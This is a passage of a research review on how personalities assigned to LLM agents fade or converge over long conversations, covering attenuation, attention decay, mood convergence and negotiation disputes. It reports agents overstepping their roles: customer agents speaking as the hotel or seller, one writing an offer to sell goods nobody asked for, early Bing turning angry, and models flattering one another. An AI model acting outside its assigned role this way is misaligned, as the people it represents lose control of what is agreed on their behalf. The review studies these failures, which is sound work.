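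Luz de Araujo and colleagues then measured how far the agent's Big Five scores lay from the character's reference profile and from the scores of the same model with no character. As the conversations went on, the agent's scores moved away from the reference profile and closer to those of the model with no character. Erratic behavior alone could explain the first change but not the second, so this is the clearest evidence so far of attenuation.

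The agents' vocabulary changed in the same direction. At the start, words like "magnificent" distinguished Gaston from the model with no character, which used phrases like "as an AI". After the full conversation, a search found 41% fewer of these distinguishing patterns. Safety behaviour also changed. Models playing a character at first complied with more harmful requests than models without one, but they refused more and more of them as the conversation went on. At the start, Gemma 3, playing the vampire Lestat, answered a question about causing someone pain, but after 102 rounds it flatly refused. An operator might welcome that change, but it is still a loss of the assigned character.

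Agents lost the assigned character faster in the task conversations than in the interviews, both on the Big Five and on ratings of style, knowledge and staying in role. The difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same amount of text. Interview questions keep prompting the agent to express the character, so its replies add more of the character to the input. Replies to forty requests for recipes and travel plans show little of the character, and each becomes an example for the next. However, answers to questions about the character's own background and expertise got worse at a similar rate in both kinds of conversation.

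Most agents used for work are in the second position. A complaints agent, for example, handles refunds and tracking numbers, and users don't ask it personal questions. The interview results therefore probably overstate how well traits hold in commercial use.

Larger models lost less of the trait, but even the largest in the study lost a statistically significant amount. All seven models date from 2025, and several are small enough to run on a single graphics card, so the rate of loss in current models may be much lower. The characters are also famous, which might make them easier to keep up than the traits an operator would typically assign. Gaston appears in a model's training data, whereas an invented purchasing agent is described only in a few lines of the system prompt.

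### Coding sessions and the default character

If an assigned trait fades towards the model's default character, the fading is easier to interpret when that default stays fixed. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) assigned no trait and tested whether a model keeps its usual assistant manner after a long stretch of programming work. They used 57 real sessions that developers had donated.

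At various points in a session, the researchers copied the conversation, asked the model an unrelated personal question in the copy, such as which programming language is its favourite, and then discarded the copy. Many models reply in a fresh chat that they don't have preferences, but after hours of debugging the same model may reply "Python" and give reasons. A judge scored how well each answer kept to the assistant manner, from 0 (no longer in it) to 3 (fully in it).

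As a control, the researchers replaced the session with meaningless filler text that had the same length and the same pattern of turns. The drift score is then

Δ = (average score after filler) − (average score after the real session)

so a positive Δ means that the real session moved the model away from its usual manner by more than an equal amount of nonsense did.

Twenty-three models from ten organisations went through one session of 1,242 turns, and 17 of them had a Δ of at least 0.30 on five questions about coding and the model itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 2.23 to 1.40, while Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, scoring 2.62 and 2.65. Claude Opus 4.1 also had a Δ near zero, but it scored only 0.88 after the filler, so its assistant manner was already weak and could not fall much further. Questions with factual answers, such as 7 times 8, showed almost no drift.

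All 23 models read the same transcript, in which a Claude model had written the agent's side. For models from other companies, the test measures how much they pick up another model's manner. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the judge. Across all 57 sessions testing Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average Δ of 0.17, while the five judges' averages ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The judges agreed more on how the models rank by drift. Newer models do not all hold their default manner better. In a later addition with models from autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

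The drift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way into the session, and declined slightly as the conversation went on. Some models changed almost at once, and others after a few dozen steps.

This probably explains why compressing the conversation did not help. When a coding session outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the application replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. If length alone caused the drift, the model should return to its usual manner for a while after the input is shortened. Ding and colleagues compared the scores before and after 169 compactions and found an average change in drift of −0.03, too small to matter by the standard they had set in advance. They also found that a shuffled session, or one from an unrelated project, shifted the model about as much as the real one. The drift seems to depend on the presence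 of coding work in the input, and after compaction the input still contains a summary of coding work, followed by more coding.

None of this shows how compaction affects an assigned trait. An application would normally keep the system prompt while shortening everything else, so the instruction "you are warm" would make up a larger share of the input. The instruction might well recover some of its effect, but an operator who relied on that would be guessing.

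### The decay of attention

The best-known explanation for why assigned traits fade concerns how models weigh their input. Li, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), and most later papers still cite it. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts, such as an instruction to always reply in French. After each round they asked a test question and used a small program to check whether the answer still followed the prompt. LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 followed its prompt about 10% less well. These models are now several generations old, so the numbers are of historical interest.

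To produce the next token (a word or piece of a word), a model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. The system prompt's share at token t is

π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, |S|)

where α(t, i) is the weight on token i and |S| is the number of tokens in the system prompt. If the model spread its attention evenly, the share would simply be |S| / t. A prompt of 200 tokens would get 20% at token 1,000 and 10% at token 2,000, whoever had written the text in between.

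Li and colleagues found a different pattern when they tracked π(t), the share of attention on the prompt, in one part of LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed roughly level while the agent was writing a reply but dropped sharply from one reply to the next. The partner's messages seem to reduce attention to the prompt, while the agent's own words hardly do.

They offer a geometric model of this. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the tokens of the system prompt all point within a narrow cone. In a simplified network, each token that the agent generates is a positively weighted mixture of earlier ones, so under some further assumptions it stays in or very near the same cone. The partner's tokens come from elsewhere and can point outside it. The smallest cone that contains everything then has to grow, and the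 original cone fills less and less of it. If the system prompt's cone has d₁ dimensions and the full conversation's has d₂, the fraction that the original still fills is, up to a constant factor, at most

ε^(d₂ − d₁)

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, is how far a token may stray and still count as inside. With ε = 0.1, a partner whose words add three dimensions reduces the fraction to about a thousandth.

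The model explains the steps in the attention curve, but it is much simpler than a real conversation. It leaves out several components of the network and compares only the sizes of the cones, not where the tokens fall inside them. A polite "Go on, what happened next?" presumably adds very few new directions, so the model would predict that a bland partner does little harm to the trait, even though most of the experiments above used bland partners.

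Li and colleagues note that they observed decaying attention and drift together but did not show that one causes the other. The best evidence for a causal link is that forcing the model to attend more to the system prompt made it follow the prompt better, though this somewhat reduced its general performance. Training with human feedback, which developers use to make models helpful, also raised attention to the system prompt, but that attention still decayed.

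Two later results show that dilution by length cannot fully explain the loss, and that the kind of text between the system prompt and the reply matters more than the amount. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that the character eroded faster in task conversations than in interviews with the same amount of text. Ding and colleagues found that filler text changed the default manner less than a real session of the same length did.

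### Why the drift has a direction

Weak attention to the system prompt also isn't enough to predict how the agent will behave. A model that paid no attention to "you are domineering" could in principle become timid, erratic or silent. The characters in *Persistent Personas?* instead became more like the same model with no assigned character.

This makes sense if the instruction and the training both shape the reply, but only the instruction loses influence during the conversation. Training changed the model's parameters, and conversation does not alter them. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a similar view of models talking with no human present, in which the character settles into whatever mode training reinforced most. Leins and colleagues add that training rewards replies that people expect and approve of, which may pull models away from personas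 that would reply differently.

A rough formula makes the idea testable. Let A be the level of a trait that the agent shows when the instruction has its full effect, D the level with no instruction, and λ the fraction of the instruction's effect that remains. Then the trait that the agent shows is

T = D + λ(A − D)

As λ falls from 1 to 0, T moves from A to D. Under the formula, traits assigned above the default should fall and traits assigned below it should rise. Traits assigned further from the default should move more points toward it, but cover the same fraction of the distance.

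We can test the last prediction with the ADHD study, because it had two personas at different distances from the default. At turn 6, the high-symptom agents scored 16.1 points above the agents with no persona, and the moderate ones scored 11.8 above. By turn 18 the gaps were 12.2 and 9.0, so both personas had kept 76% of their distance. The match is closer than I would expect from such a crude formula, and some of it must be luck, since individual models kept anywhere from 69% to 86% of the high persona's distance.

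The check can't distinguish a move towards the default from a general decline in symptoms, because the default score is close to zero. If the conversation gradually offered fewer occasions for symptoms, both gaps would shrink in the same way. The low-symptom persona doesn't help separate the two explanations because it started at 0.1 and had no room to fall. The fictional characters are better evidence because their profiles differ from the default on several traits at once.

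Refusals of harmless requests don't fit a return to the default so neatly. At the start, models in character refused more of these requests than models without a character, so a return to the default should have made refusals less frequent. They became more frequent during the interviews instead. Many were refusals to give information about public or fictional people, and the interviews may have encouraged the agent to treat these requests as personal questions.

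A model's default behavior also changes during a conversation. With no persona assigned, Claude showed more ADHD symptoms as the workday conversations went on. The coding sessions made most models more willing to state preferences, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that therapy-like and philosophical conversations lead models away from their usual assistant character. D in the formula should therefore be the default at the same point in the same conversation. A researcher who measures it only once, in a fresh chat, may mistake a shift in the default for a loss of the trait, or miss a loss because the default has shifted the other way.

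### Which traits should last longest

If assigned traits fade towards the model's default, traits close to that default should change less. Developers train assistants to be friendly, patient and accommodating, so warm and calm agents should keep their assigned traits better in long conversations than cold, irritable or domineering ones. This is an inference from the direction of drift, and none of these studies compared a warm agent with a cold one over the same conversations.

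The closest test is by Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*. They wrote 100 scripts for the user's side of a conversation, each 100 turns long, about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. They ran every script with three models under three conditions: a cold persona that was helpful but distant and showed no empathy, a sarcastic persona, and no persona. A model judge, calibrated against human ratings, scored all 90,000 replies. The cold agents grew warmer over the conversation and the sarcastic ones less adversarial, so both moved towards the default. The user's words were the same in every condition, so the partner can't have treated the cold agents differently.

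The result supports half of the inference. Reani and colleagues did not assign a warm persona, so we don't know whether one would have changed less. An agent that shows no empathy is also at the bottom of the scale, so its score can only rise. The mental health scripts may not be neutral, because a user who describes a crisis gives the agent reasons to show sympathy regardless of how long the conversation is. The three models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were well behind the best available when the experiment ran in April 2026.

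Most of the eight fictional characters are conceited, scheming or imperious, and they too became more like a helpful assistant. Again, there was no kind, patient character for comparison.

A hypothetical example shows how large the asymmetry could be. Suppose a model has a default warmth of 60 and its instructions keep 76% of their effect, as in the ADHD study. An agent that starts at a warmth of 80 would drop to about 75, while one that starts at 20 would rise to about 30. The cold agent moves twice as far, although both instructions lose the same share of their effect.

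If the instruction stopped working altogether, both agents would score 60. Customers of the warm agent might never notice the change, but the cold agent would have a different personality.

The purchasing agent is supposed to be warm, which the model's training supports, and firm, which the training probably works against. If the model's default dominance is 35 and the agent starts at 80, its dominance falls below 65 once the instruction has lost more than a third of its effect. Its warmth stays at 60 or more however much the instruction fades, as long as the model's default warmth doesn't change. So if the agent fails with a civil supplier, it will probably stay friendly but start to concede on the delivery date.

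## Taking on the partner's role, tone or mood

In February 2023 Microsoft gave early users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* describes chats in which Bing claimed to be sentient, or angrily ended the session after a user questioned its answers. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions users could provoke replies outside the chatbot's "designed tone". Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes tried to "respond or reflect in the tone in which it is being asked".

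The second cause is a form of convergence. Microsoft first addressed length, announcing in a follow-up post that it would cap sessions at five turns, with a question and its reply counted as one turn. The cap also gave users fewer chances to set an angry tone, so it can't show which cause mattered more. Bing's usual tone may also have come from training, instructions or both, so the episode is weak evidence about any one assigned trait.

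### Why a partner's manner can spread

A model continues a text that includes the partner's messages, and in human writing neighbouring passages tend to match. A formal letter, for example, usually gets a formal answer. Chat systems mark who wrote each message, and developers train models to write only the assistant's side, but the rest of the input also affects the reply and can work against these marks.

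Convergence is easy to confuse with attenuation, and adding one term to the rough formula for attenuation shows why:

T = λA + κP + (1 − λ − κ)D

As before, T is the trait level the agent shows, A is the assigned level, D is the default level, and λ is the weight of the instruction. P is the trait level in the partner's messages, and κ is the partner's weight. For dominance, κ could be negative, as complementarity predicts.

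Suppose an agent has an assigned warmth of 80 and a default of 60, with λ = 0.7 and κ = 0.1. It shows a warmth of 76 with a partner whose warmth is 80, and 70 with a partner whose warmth is 20. The 6-point difference is κ times the 60-point difference between the partners. An experimenter can therefore estimate κ by changing only the partner, assuming λ stays the same.

If the partner behaves like the model's default, P equals D and κ drops out of the formula. The agent then ends up behaving the same way whether it is copying its partner or reverting to its training, which is a problem for some of the best-known evidence of convergence.

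### Customers who talk like sellers

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, had pairs of agents arrange hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. They combined 22 customer agents, some of which were the same model at different levels of reasoning effort, with three seller agents, and the 66 configurations produced more than 2,500 conversations. Each system prompt gave the agent a role, a goal and a private scoring rule. For example, a hotel customer gained a point for every dollar of its $150 budget it saved, while the hotel's agent gained from higher profits.

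The two sides had different goals, but they were not hostile. The hotel prompts told both agents to be friendly, and some deals could benefit both. The experiment therefore shows how an agent can lose its role when its partner is friendly.

In one conversation, the hotel's agent confirmed a room for a Mr. Smith, and the customer's agent replied as if it were the hotel's, saying that Mr. Smith's reservation was confirmed and that "we look forward to welcoming you". Shekkizhar and colleagues call this echoing and used a model judge to detect it. It occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the customer's model. Across the different kinds of sale, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64 to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2 to 10%, while GPT-4o ranged from 17% in supply contracts to 58% in car sales. The small Llama 3.1 8B echoed less often than many larger models, at 11.5%, so the rate does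 not simply fall as models become more capable. All these models are now well behind the best available.

Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations without reasoning to 32.7%, 32.8% and 32.9% at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The written reasoning rarely included a check on the agent's own role. More explicit prompts also helped only modestly.

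The measured rates depend on the judge. Four judges found echoing in 28% to 46% of the same sample. The main judge gave the lowest figure and agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of 150 conversations. It flagged about 95% of the cases that people identified, and people confirmed about 87% of the cases it flagged, so the lower figure is probably closer to the true rate.

The usual measure of success, a completed transaction, would not have revealed the problem. About 93% of all the conversations met that measure, and Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in those. They argue that echoing leads to worse terms for one side. That is plausible, but in one of their examples the confusion saved the customer $1,000. A dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer's agent, now talking like a dealer, offered to include the camera for a total of $35,000,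 and the dealer's agent agreed.

### When echoing starts

Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average (median 8) and became more likely as conversations went on. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that this may happen because attention to the instructions decays, which is also the explanation given for attenuation.

The agent may slip at turn 8 because the booking is complete, rather than because it has forgotten its instructions. Conversations with echoing lasted only 9.6 turns on average, so the typical slip came near the end, when one side confirms the deal and both say goodbye. Several of the published examples are closing messages of this kind. Service staff usually write these messages, and training data presumably contains far more of them from the seller's side than from the buyer's. Testing negotiations that reach confirmation at turn 3 or turn 20 would help separate the two explanations.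 GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed least, and their slips came around turns 3 and 4.

### Copying the partner or returning to the default

A customer agent that talks like hotel staff has taken on its partner's role, but it may be falling back on the way AI assistants usually talk rather than copying its partner. Customer agents echoed more than seller agents in all three kinds of sale, while copying alone should make both echo about equally. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from training, because models mostly learn to play the helpful service provider. The difference isn't conclusive, though, because they tested 22 customer agents against only three seller agents, which they describe as low-echoing.

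One case is hard to explain as copying. A supplier's agent admitted that it had no details of the battery cells the customer wanted. The customer's agent, running on OpenAI's reasoning model o3, answered "Great news" and wrote a formal offer to sell 100,000 cells at $3.20 each. The supplier's agent had made no such offer for it to copy.

In a separate test with medical consultations, echoing was rarer, and most models showed none. When it did occur, agents again shifted toward the more helpful and expert role. One patient agent, for example, began to interpret its own blood sugar readings as if it were the doctor. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the clear difference in authority between doctor and patient helps agents stay in their roles.

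If the purchasing agent echoed a supplier, it might stay just as warm, but its firmness would no longer help the buyer.

### Agents in opposite moods

Experimenters can test for convergence more directly with moods, because they can place two agents at opposite ends of a scale. Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues did this with four open-weight models in *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025). The system prompt gave each agent a name, age, nationality and current mood. They ran ten 20-round conversations for each model and pairing, and a trained classifier scored each message for valence (how pleasant the mood is) and arousal (how excited it is).

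The pairing of a happy, excited agent with an unhappy, excited one gave these average gaps in valence, on a five-point scale.

| Model | Gap at the start | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The gap closed by round 8 in Gemma 2, quickly in Llama 3.2, and only near the end in Llama 3. Mistral's agents largely kept their different moods in this pairing. The differences between models matter less than the general pattern, because each pairing had ten conversations and the models are small and old.

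The gap between two agents' moods can narrow because either one changes. In Llama 3.2, the unhappy agent became happier. One conversation opens with a character named Alex predicting disaster, and two replies later Alex is laughing and calling the other character impossible but lovable. The models also generally wrote more pleasantly than instructed, often by more than two points when the assigned mood was negative, so much of the apparent convergence may be a return to a cheerful default.

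The pairing of an angry agent with a calm, neutral one supports this reading. In Llama 3.2, the valence of both agents rose until it was nearly positive. Neither agent started in a pleasant mood, so copying the partner cannot explain the change.

In some conversations, the agents also said goodbye after about ten exchanges, but the experiment continued and they kept exchanging farewells until round 20. Farewells sound much alike whatever the speakers' moods, so they may account for some of the similarity at the end.

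The unpleasant agents gave way more than the pleasant ones, which is mildly encouraging for an operator who wants a warm agent. But the prompt assigned moods, describing what the character was "currently" feeling, and a bad mood can lift without any change in personality. The pleasant agents also faced an unpleasant partner only briefly, because the partner soon cheered up, whereas an angry supplier may stay angry for longer.

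### Language that moves away from the default

An early experiment, reported in *LLM Agents in Interaction* (Frisch and Giulianelli, 2024), found that agents shifted after reading another agent's writing. It gave GPT-3.5 agents one of two personalities. The "creative" agents were extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience, and the "analytical" ones were the opposite on all five traits. Each agent wrote a personal story, either alone or after reading a story by an agent of the other type.

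When the agents wrote alone, a simple classifier could tell the creative agents from the analytical ones by word counts 98.5% of the time. After the agents had read each other's stories, its accuracy fell to about 66%, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. The creative agents changed more, and began using more words for sadness and other negative emotions. Models tend to write cheerfully by default, so this shift looks more like real convergence than the result of the mood experiment does. Frisch and Giulianelli suggest that the analytical agents changed less because their prompt described them as closed to experience.

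The questionnaire results were different. The creative agents' self-reports stayed the same, while the analytical agents' self-reports moved towards those of the creative agents. But they moved even further in the control condition, where the agents had written alone, so the shift is not evidence of the partner's influence.

The experiment is now of historical interest. In each interaction, the agent read one story and wrote another. An agent that continues a sad story will use sad words even if its personality has not changed.

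### Assigned personality and the spread of alarm

These experiments treat the assigned trait as something a partner may weaken. The trait may also determine how strongly the partner affects the agent. In the formula, κ would then depend on A, so a calm agent would pick up less of its partner's agitation than a nervous one would.

Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, studied how emotion spreads between agents in a simulated crowd. About every three seconds, a model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) received an agent's Big Five profile, current mood, last six memories, and a description of what its neighbours were visibly doing, then chose the agent's new mood and behaviour. No rule passed emotion directly from one agent to another.

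In one scenario, 24 agents heard an ambiguous alarm in a building. Durupinar set the crowd's average neuroticism to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents were in an unpleasant, agitated state in 30%, 83% and 92% of the model's updates respectively. Their visible behaviour differed even more, with signs of alarm, such as screaming or fleeing, in 4%, 70% and 98% of updates.

Calm agents also stayed fairly calm among panicking ones. When Durupinar put four composed, conscientious agents into a crowd with one panicked member, the four had an average arousal of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.52 for the others. They called out reassurance, and although most of the crowd still panicked, the other agents showed signs of alarm in 31% of updates, compared with 46% when the crowd had no calm agents.

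In a third scenario, which is closer to a hostile partner, eighteen agents had to pass through a narrow gate, and up to four of them were angry provocateurs. In a crowd with low agreeableness and fairly low neuroticism, signs of anger rose from 31% of updates with no provocateurs to 54% with four. In an average crowd they rose only from 8% to 14%, and fear was more common. Reactions to the same provocation therefore depended on the assigned personality, which Vaccaro and Curhan need if a warm agent is to stay warm with a hostile counterpart.

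However, the design makes it easy for traits to last. The model reread the agent's personality at every update and saw only six short memories, so a long history could never outweigh the personality instruction. It also read descriptions of other agents' behaviour, such as how many were shouting, whereas a negotiating agent reads the insults themselves and its own earlier replies.

The results also depended on the model. In a scenario with four panicked agents at one end of a line, alarm spread in every run with Gemini but in none of the 20 runs with GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o-mini's four agents did not stay panicked. Their average valence was −0.31, compared with −0.94 under Gemini, and they showed almost no outward alarm for the others to respond to. Those runs therefore provide little evidence of how well GPT-4o-mini would keep a calm personality near someone who was really panicking.

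### Hostile comments on MoltBook

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected a month of activity by 148,000 agents on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, including more than three million comments. They used a model to label comments that openly attacked another agent. Most of these comments got no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents tend to disengage from conflict instead of escalating it.

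Agents' silence after hostile comments is weak evidence of restraint, because agents on this site rarely replied to anything. About two thirds of posts received no comments, and long exchanges were very rare. Showing that agents avoid hostility in particular would require comparing how often they replied to hostile and friendly comments. The neutral replies are better evidence, since those agents did respond and mostly did not retaliate.

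Hostile posts and comments were still followed by more hostility in the same thread. When the original post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments below it were hostile, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but a divisive topic could provoke the first attack and the later ones independently. Argumentative agents may also choose to join arguments.

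The two findings are compatible. An agent can answer most insults calmly and still be several times more likely than normal to reply with an insult. An average over all replies would make such an agent look steady.

The data provide less evidence about assigned traits. Feng and colleagues compared the agents' posts and comments with their declared personas, and the average similarity fell from 0.509 after one day to 0.476 after seven. Random pairings of personas and content had a median similarity of 0.491, so the match was only slightly above chance even after one day. The comparison also treats a persona as a statement of interests. An agent's similarity score could fall because it changed topics or posted spam, even if it stayed just as friendly, and spam from a token-trading scheme made up 57% of all posts on the site.

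### Whether a human partner would have the same effect

Most of this evidence comes from conversations between models. Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing is specific to these conversations, because a person would notice and correct a customer agent that had started acting as the hotel. In their examples, the seller's agent often continued without correcting it. They did not test the claim with people.

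*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* gives a more detailed picture of how models affect each other. Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They turned each final message into a text embedding and measured how much closer two models came:

C = 1 − (distance after debating each other) / (distance after each debated its own copy)

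C is 0% when the models ended as far apart as usual and 100% when their final messages had the same embedding. It averaged 23.6% over 17 pairs, ranging from 68% for GPT-4o mini paired with GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 paired with Gemini Flash.

Some of this closeness probably comes from content, since two final messages from the same debate tend to discuss the same points, while messages from different debates may not. But a model judge also detected conversational habits spreading between partners. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more. Several models that tended to flatter their partners received more flattery in return.

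Partners influenced some models more than others. On average, Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards where its partner would have ended up talking to a copy of itself, and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. An agent's steadiness therefore depends on its partner's model as well as its own model and prompt. When assigned a side to argue, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to report more neutral views as the debate went on, whichever side they had, while Grok kept a strong position.

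Two models can also amplify a tendency they share. Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's finding that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy responded to the other's positive tone with a slightly stronger one.

The debates had no human partners, so they can't show which of these effects would disappear if the partner were human. The Bing episode suggests that models would still reflect a partner's tone, because Bing's partners were people. Human partners might even affect tone more.

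Suppose an agent starts with a warmth of 80 and its partner with 20. This example ignores the pull of the instruction and the default. If both are models and each moves 10% of the way toward the other in every exchange, the gap shrinks from 60 points to about 6 after ten exchanges, and the agent's warmth falls to about 53. If the partner is a person who stays at 20, only the agent moves. After ten exchanges, its warmth has fallen to about 41, which is still about 21 points above the partner's.

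The two models converge more by the usual measure, but the agent with the stubborn human partner loses more of its warmth. Experiments between models could therefore overstate how often agents swap roles or drift into mutual praise, and understate how much a persistently hostile person changes an agent's tone. An experimenter who uses a model as the angry supplier should rate the supplier's messages as well as the agent's, because the supplier may no longer be angry by round 10.

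## Assigned traits in angry disputes

Most of the agents that drifted towards their partners were arranging sales or chatting, so they lacked the grievance that can keep agents hostile in a dispute. Researchers at the University of Southern California have run three experiments in which agents with assigned Big Five traits argue the same dispute. In two of the experiments, they can compare the agents with hundreds of people who had that dispute.

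### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

The quarrel comes from *KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025), a collection of role-played disputes between people from more than 75 countries. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one, while the seller believes it was the right one and that all sales are final. Each side reads a different version of events and learns that the other has posted a damaging review. They then argue by text message over the refund, the two reviews and who should apologise. Before they start, each person divides 100 points among these issues according to how much they care about each, and the points they secure determine their bonus. After eight messages, either side can walk away for a small fixed payment.

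Some of these disputes turn nasty, even though the jersey is fictional. In one, the buyer writes "Go screw yourself" and the seller calls the buyer a liar and a thief. About 18% of the disputes end with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar exercise where the two sides have no history and are only making a deal.

Hale and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the anger in each message. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. Sellers returned the anger in disputes that collapsed, and buyers grew angrier still, while in disputes that ended in agreement, sellers held back and buyers calmed down. The researchers grouped the disputes by outcome, so this pattern doesn't prove that restraint produced the agreements. Some buyers may have been easier to stay calm with. A shop that assigns warmth to a complaints agent hopes to calm buyers in the same way, but the trait only helps if the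 agent stays warm through repeated accusations.

### Angrier than people

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, replaced both people in a dispute with copies of the same model. Each agent's prompt described its personality with fifteen adjectives, three for each Big Five trait, from 70 pairs of opposites. The prompt used "very" before an adjective for a high level of the trait, "a bit" for a low level, and no modifier for a medium level. Opposite adjectives at these three strengths gave each trait six levels. A strongly agreeable agent might be "very kind, very trusting, very generous", and a slightly disagreeable one "a bit unkind". The researchers drew the profiles so that their spread matched the personalities of the people in 248 KODIS disputes.

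The researchers ran 250 disputes with each of four models. A trained classifier scored the anger in every message from 0 to 1. The researchers then scaled every dispute to the same length and took the area under its anger curve, which is roughly the average anger per message. Each model's average below is the human average plus that model's reported gap.

| Both sides played by | Average anger | Gap from people | Disputes with a walk-away |
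|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.286 | – | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.469 | 0.183 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.472 | 0.186 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.498 | 0.212 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.653 | 0.367 | 0% |

Kwon and colleagues find it surprising that "agreeable" agents were so much angrier than people. However, they report anger for each model as a whole and do not separate agents with high and low agreeableness. The result shows that agents with human-like personality profiles did not have human levels of anger. It doesn't show whether assigning an agent the trait "very kind" rather than "very unkind" made it less angry.

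The classifier probably overstates how hostile the models were. Claude had by far the highest anger score, yet its agents almost never walked away. In a published example, Claude's buyer writes that both sides feel hurt and offers to remove its review in exchange for an apology for "those terrible names". This message gets an anger score of 0.83. The whole example averages about 0.65, the same as Claude's overall average, and it ends with the buyer thanking the seller for understanding. The agents keep bringing up the insults in the reviews, such as "LIAR AND A CROOK", and those words may be raising the scores. Nothing in the example is as hostile as what the two people in the jersey dispute wrote to each other.

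In the same example, the seller's anger score averages 0.64, but none of its five scored messages is close to that. They score 0.98, 0.90, 0.15, 0.96 and 0.21, even though the seller's personality prompt stayed the same throughout.

Kwon and colleagues compared the shapes of the anger curves using dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one curve along the time axis to fit another as closely as possible, then adds up the remaining differences. The average distance was 0.86 between two human disputes, about 1.05 between a GPT-4.1 dispute and a human one, and about 1.32 between a GPT-4.1 mini dispute and a human one. Disputes between copies of the same model also resembled one another more than human disputes did. Experimenters may welcome this consistency between conversations, but it doesn't show that agents stay consistent within a conversation, because agents that always lost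 their composure at the fifth message would also produce similar curves.

### Counting escalation

In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, much the same team (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) also studied the tactics agents use in disputes. They ran 500 disputes between GPT-4o mini agents and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-4o labeled each side's moves. Threats, accusations, and appeals to rules or fairness count as competitive. Proposals, concessions, statements of need, and expressions of optimism count as cooperative. Most other moves, such as questions about the facts, count as neutral. GPT-4o's labels were right 81% of the time on 25 human disputes.

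From these labels, the researchers calculated how each side responds to the other's last move. Write C for a competitive move and O for any other move, and N(O → C) for the number of times the partner made an O move and the agent answered with a C move. Then

escalation = N(O → C) / N(O)

de-escalation = N(C → O) / N(C)

competitive reciprocity = N(C → C) / N(C)

where N(O) and N(C) count the partner's moves. There is a matching ratio for answering cooperation with cooperation.

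Suppose a supplier makes 8 competitive moves and 12 other moves. The purchasing agent answers 5 of the competitive moves without competing and 3 of the other moves by competing. Its de-escalation is 5/8 = 0.625, its escalation is 3/12 = 0.25, and its competitive reciprocity is 3/8 = 0.375.

The agent competed in 6 of its 20 replies. Another agent could also compete in 6 of 20 but never in reply to a competitive move, which would give it a de-escalation of 1 and an escalation of 0.5. That agent stays calm when attacked but starts fights at other times. Counting competitive moves alone would not distinguish the two agents.

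A high escalation score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent was cold, because "According to the policy, I cannot give you a refund" counts as a competitive move, just as "You are a liar" does. An agent assigned to be warm and firm might politely repeat the first sentence and get a high score for doing what its operator wanted. On the interpersonal circumplex, these ratios are closer to a measure of dominance than of warmth.

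In the study's results for Claude, higher assigned agreeableness clearly reduced competitive reciprocity but left de-escalation unchanged. If every reply were either competitive or not, the two ratios would add up to 1, as 0.625 and 0.375 do, and a fall in one would raise the other. They probably moved separately because one message can contain both a threat and an offer, and so count towards both ratios. An agent can therefore get credit for de-escalating while still making threats.

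### Which traits made a difference

Kwon and colleagues used regression to estimate how each ratio depends on the agent's five traits, its partner's five traits, and whether the agent is the buyer or the seller. The table lists the statistically significant trait effects in percentage points per unit of the trait. It uses the study's detailed results because the main text's summary omits the effects on reciprocity for Claude.

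| | Competitive reciprocity | Escalation | De-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
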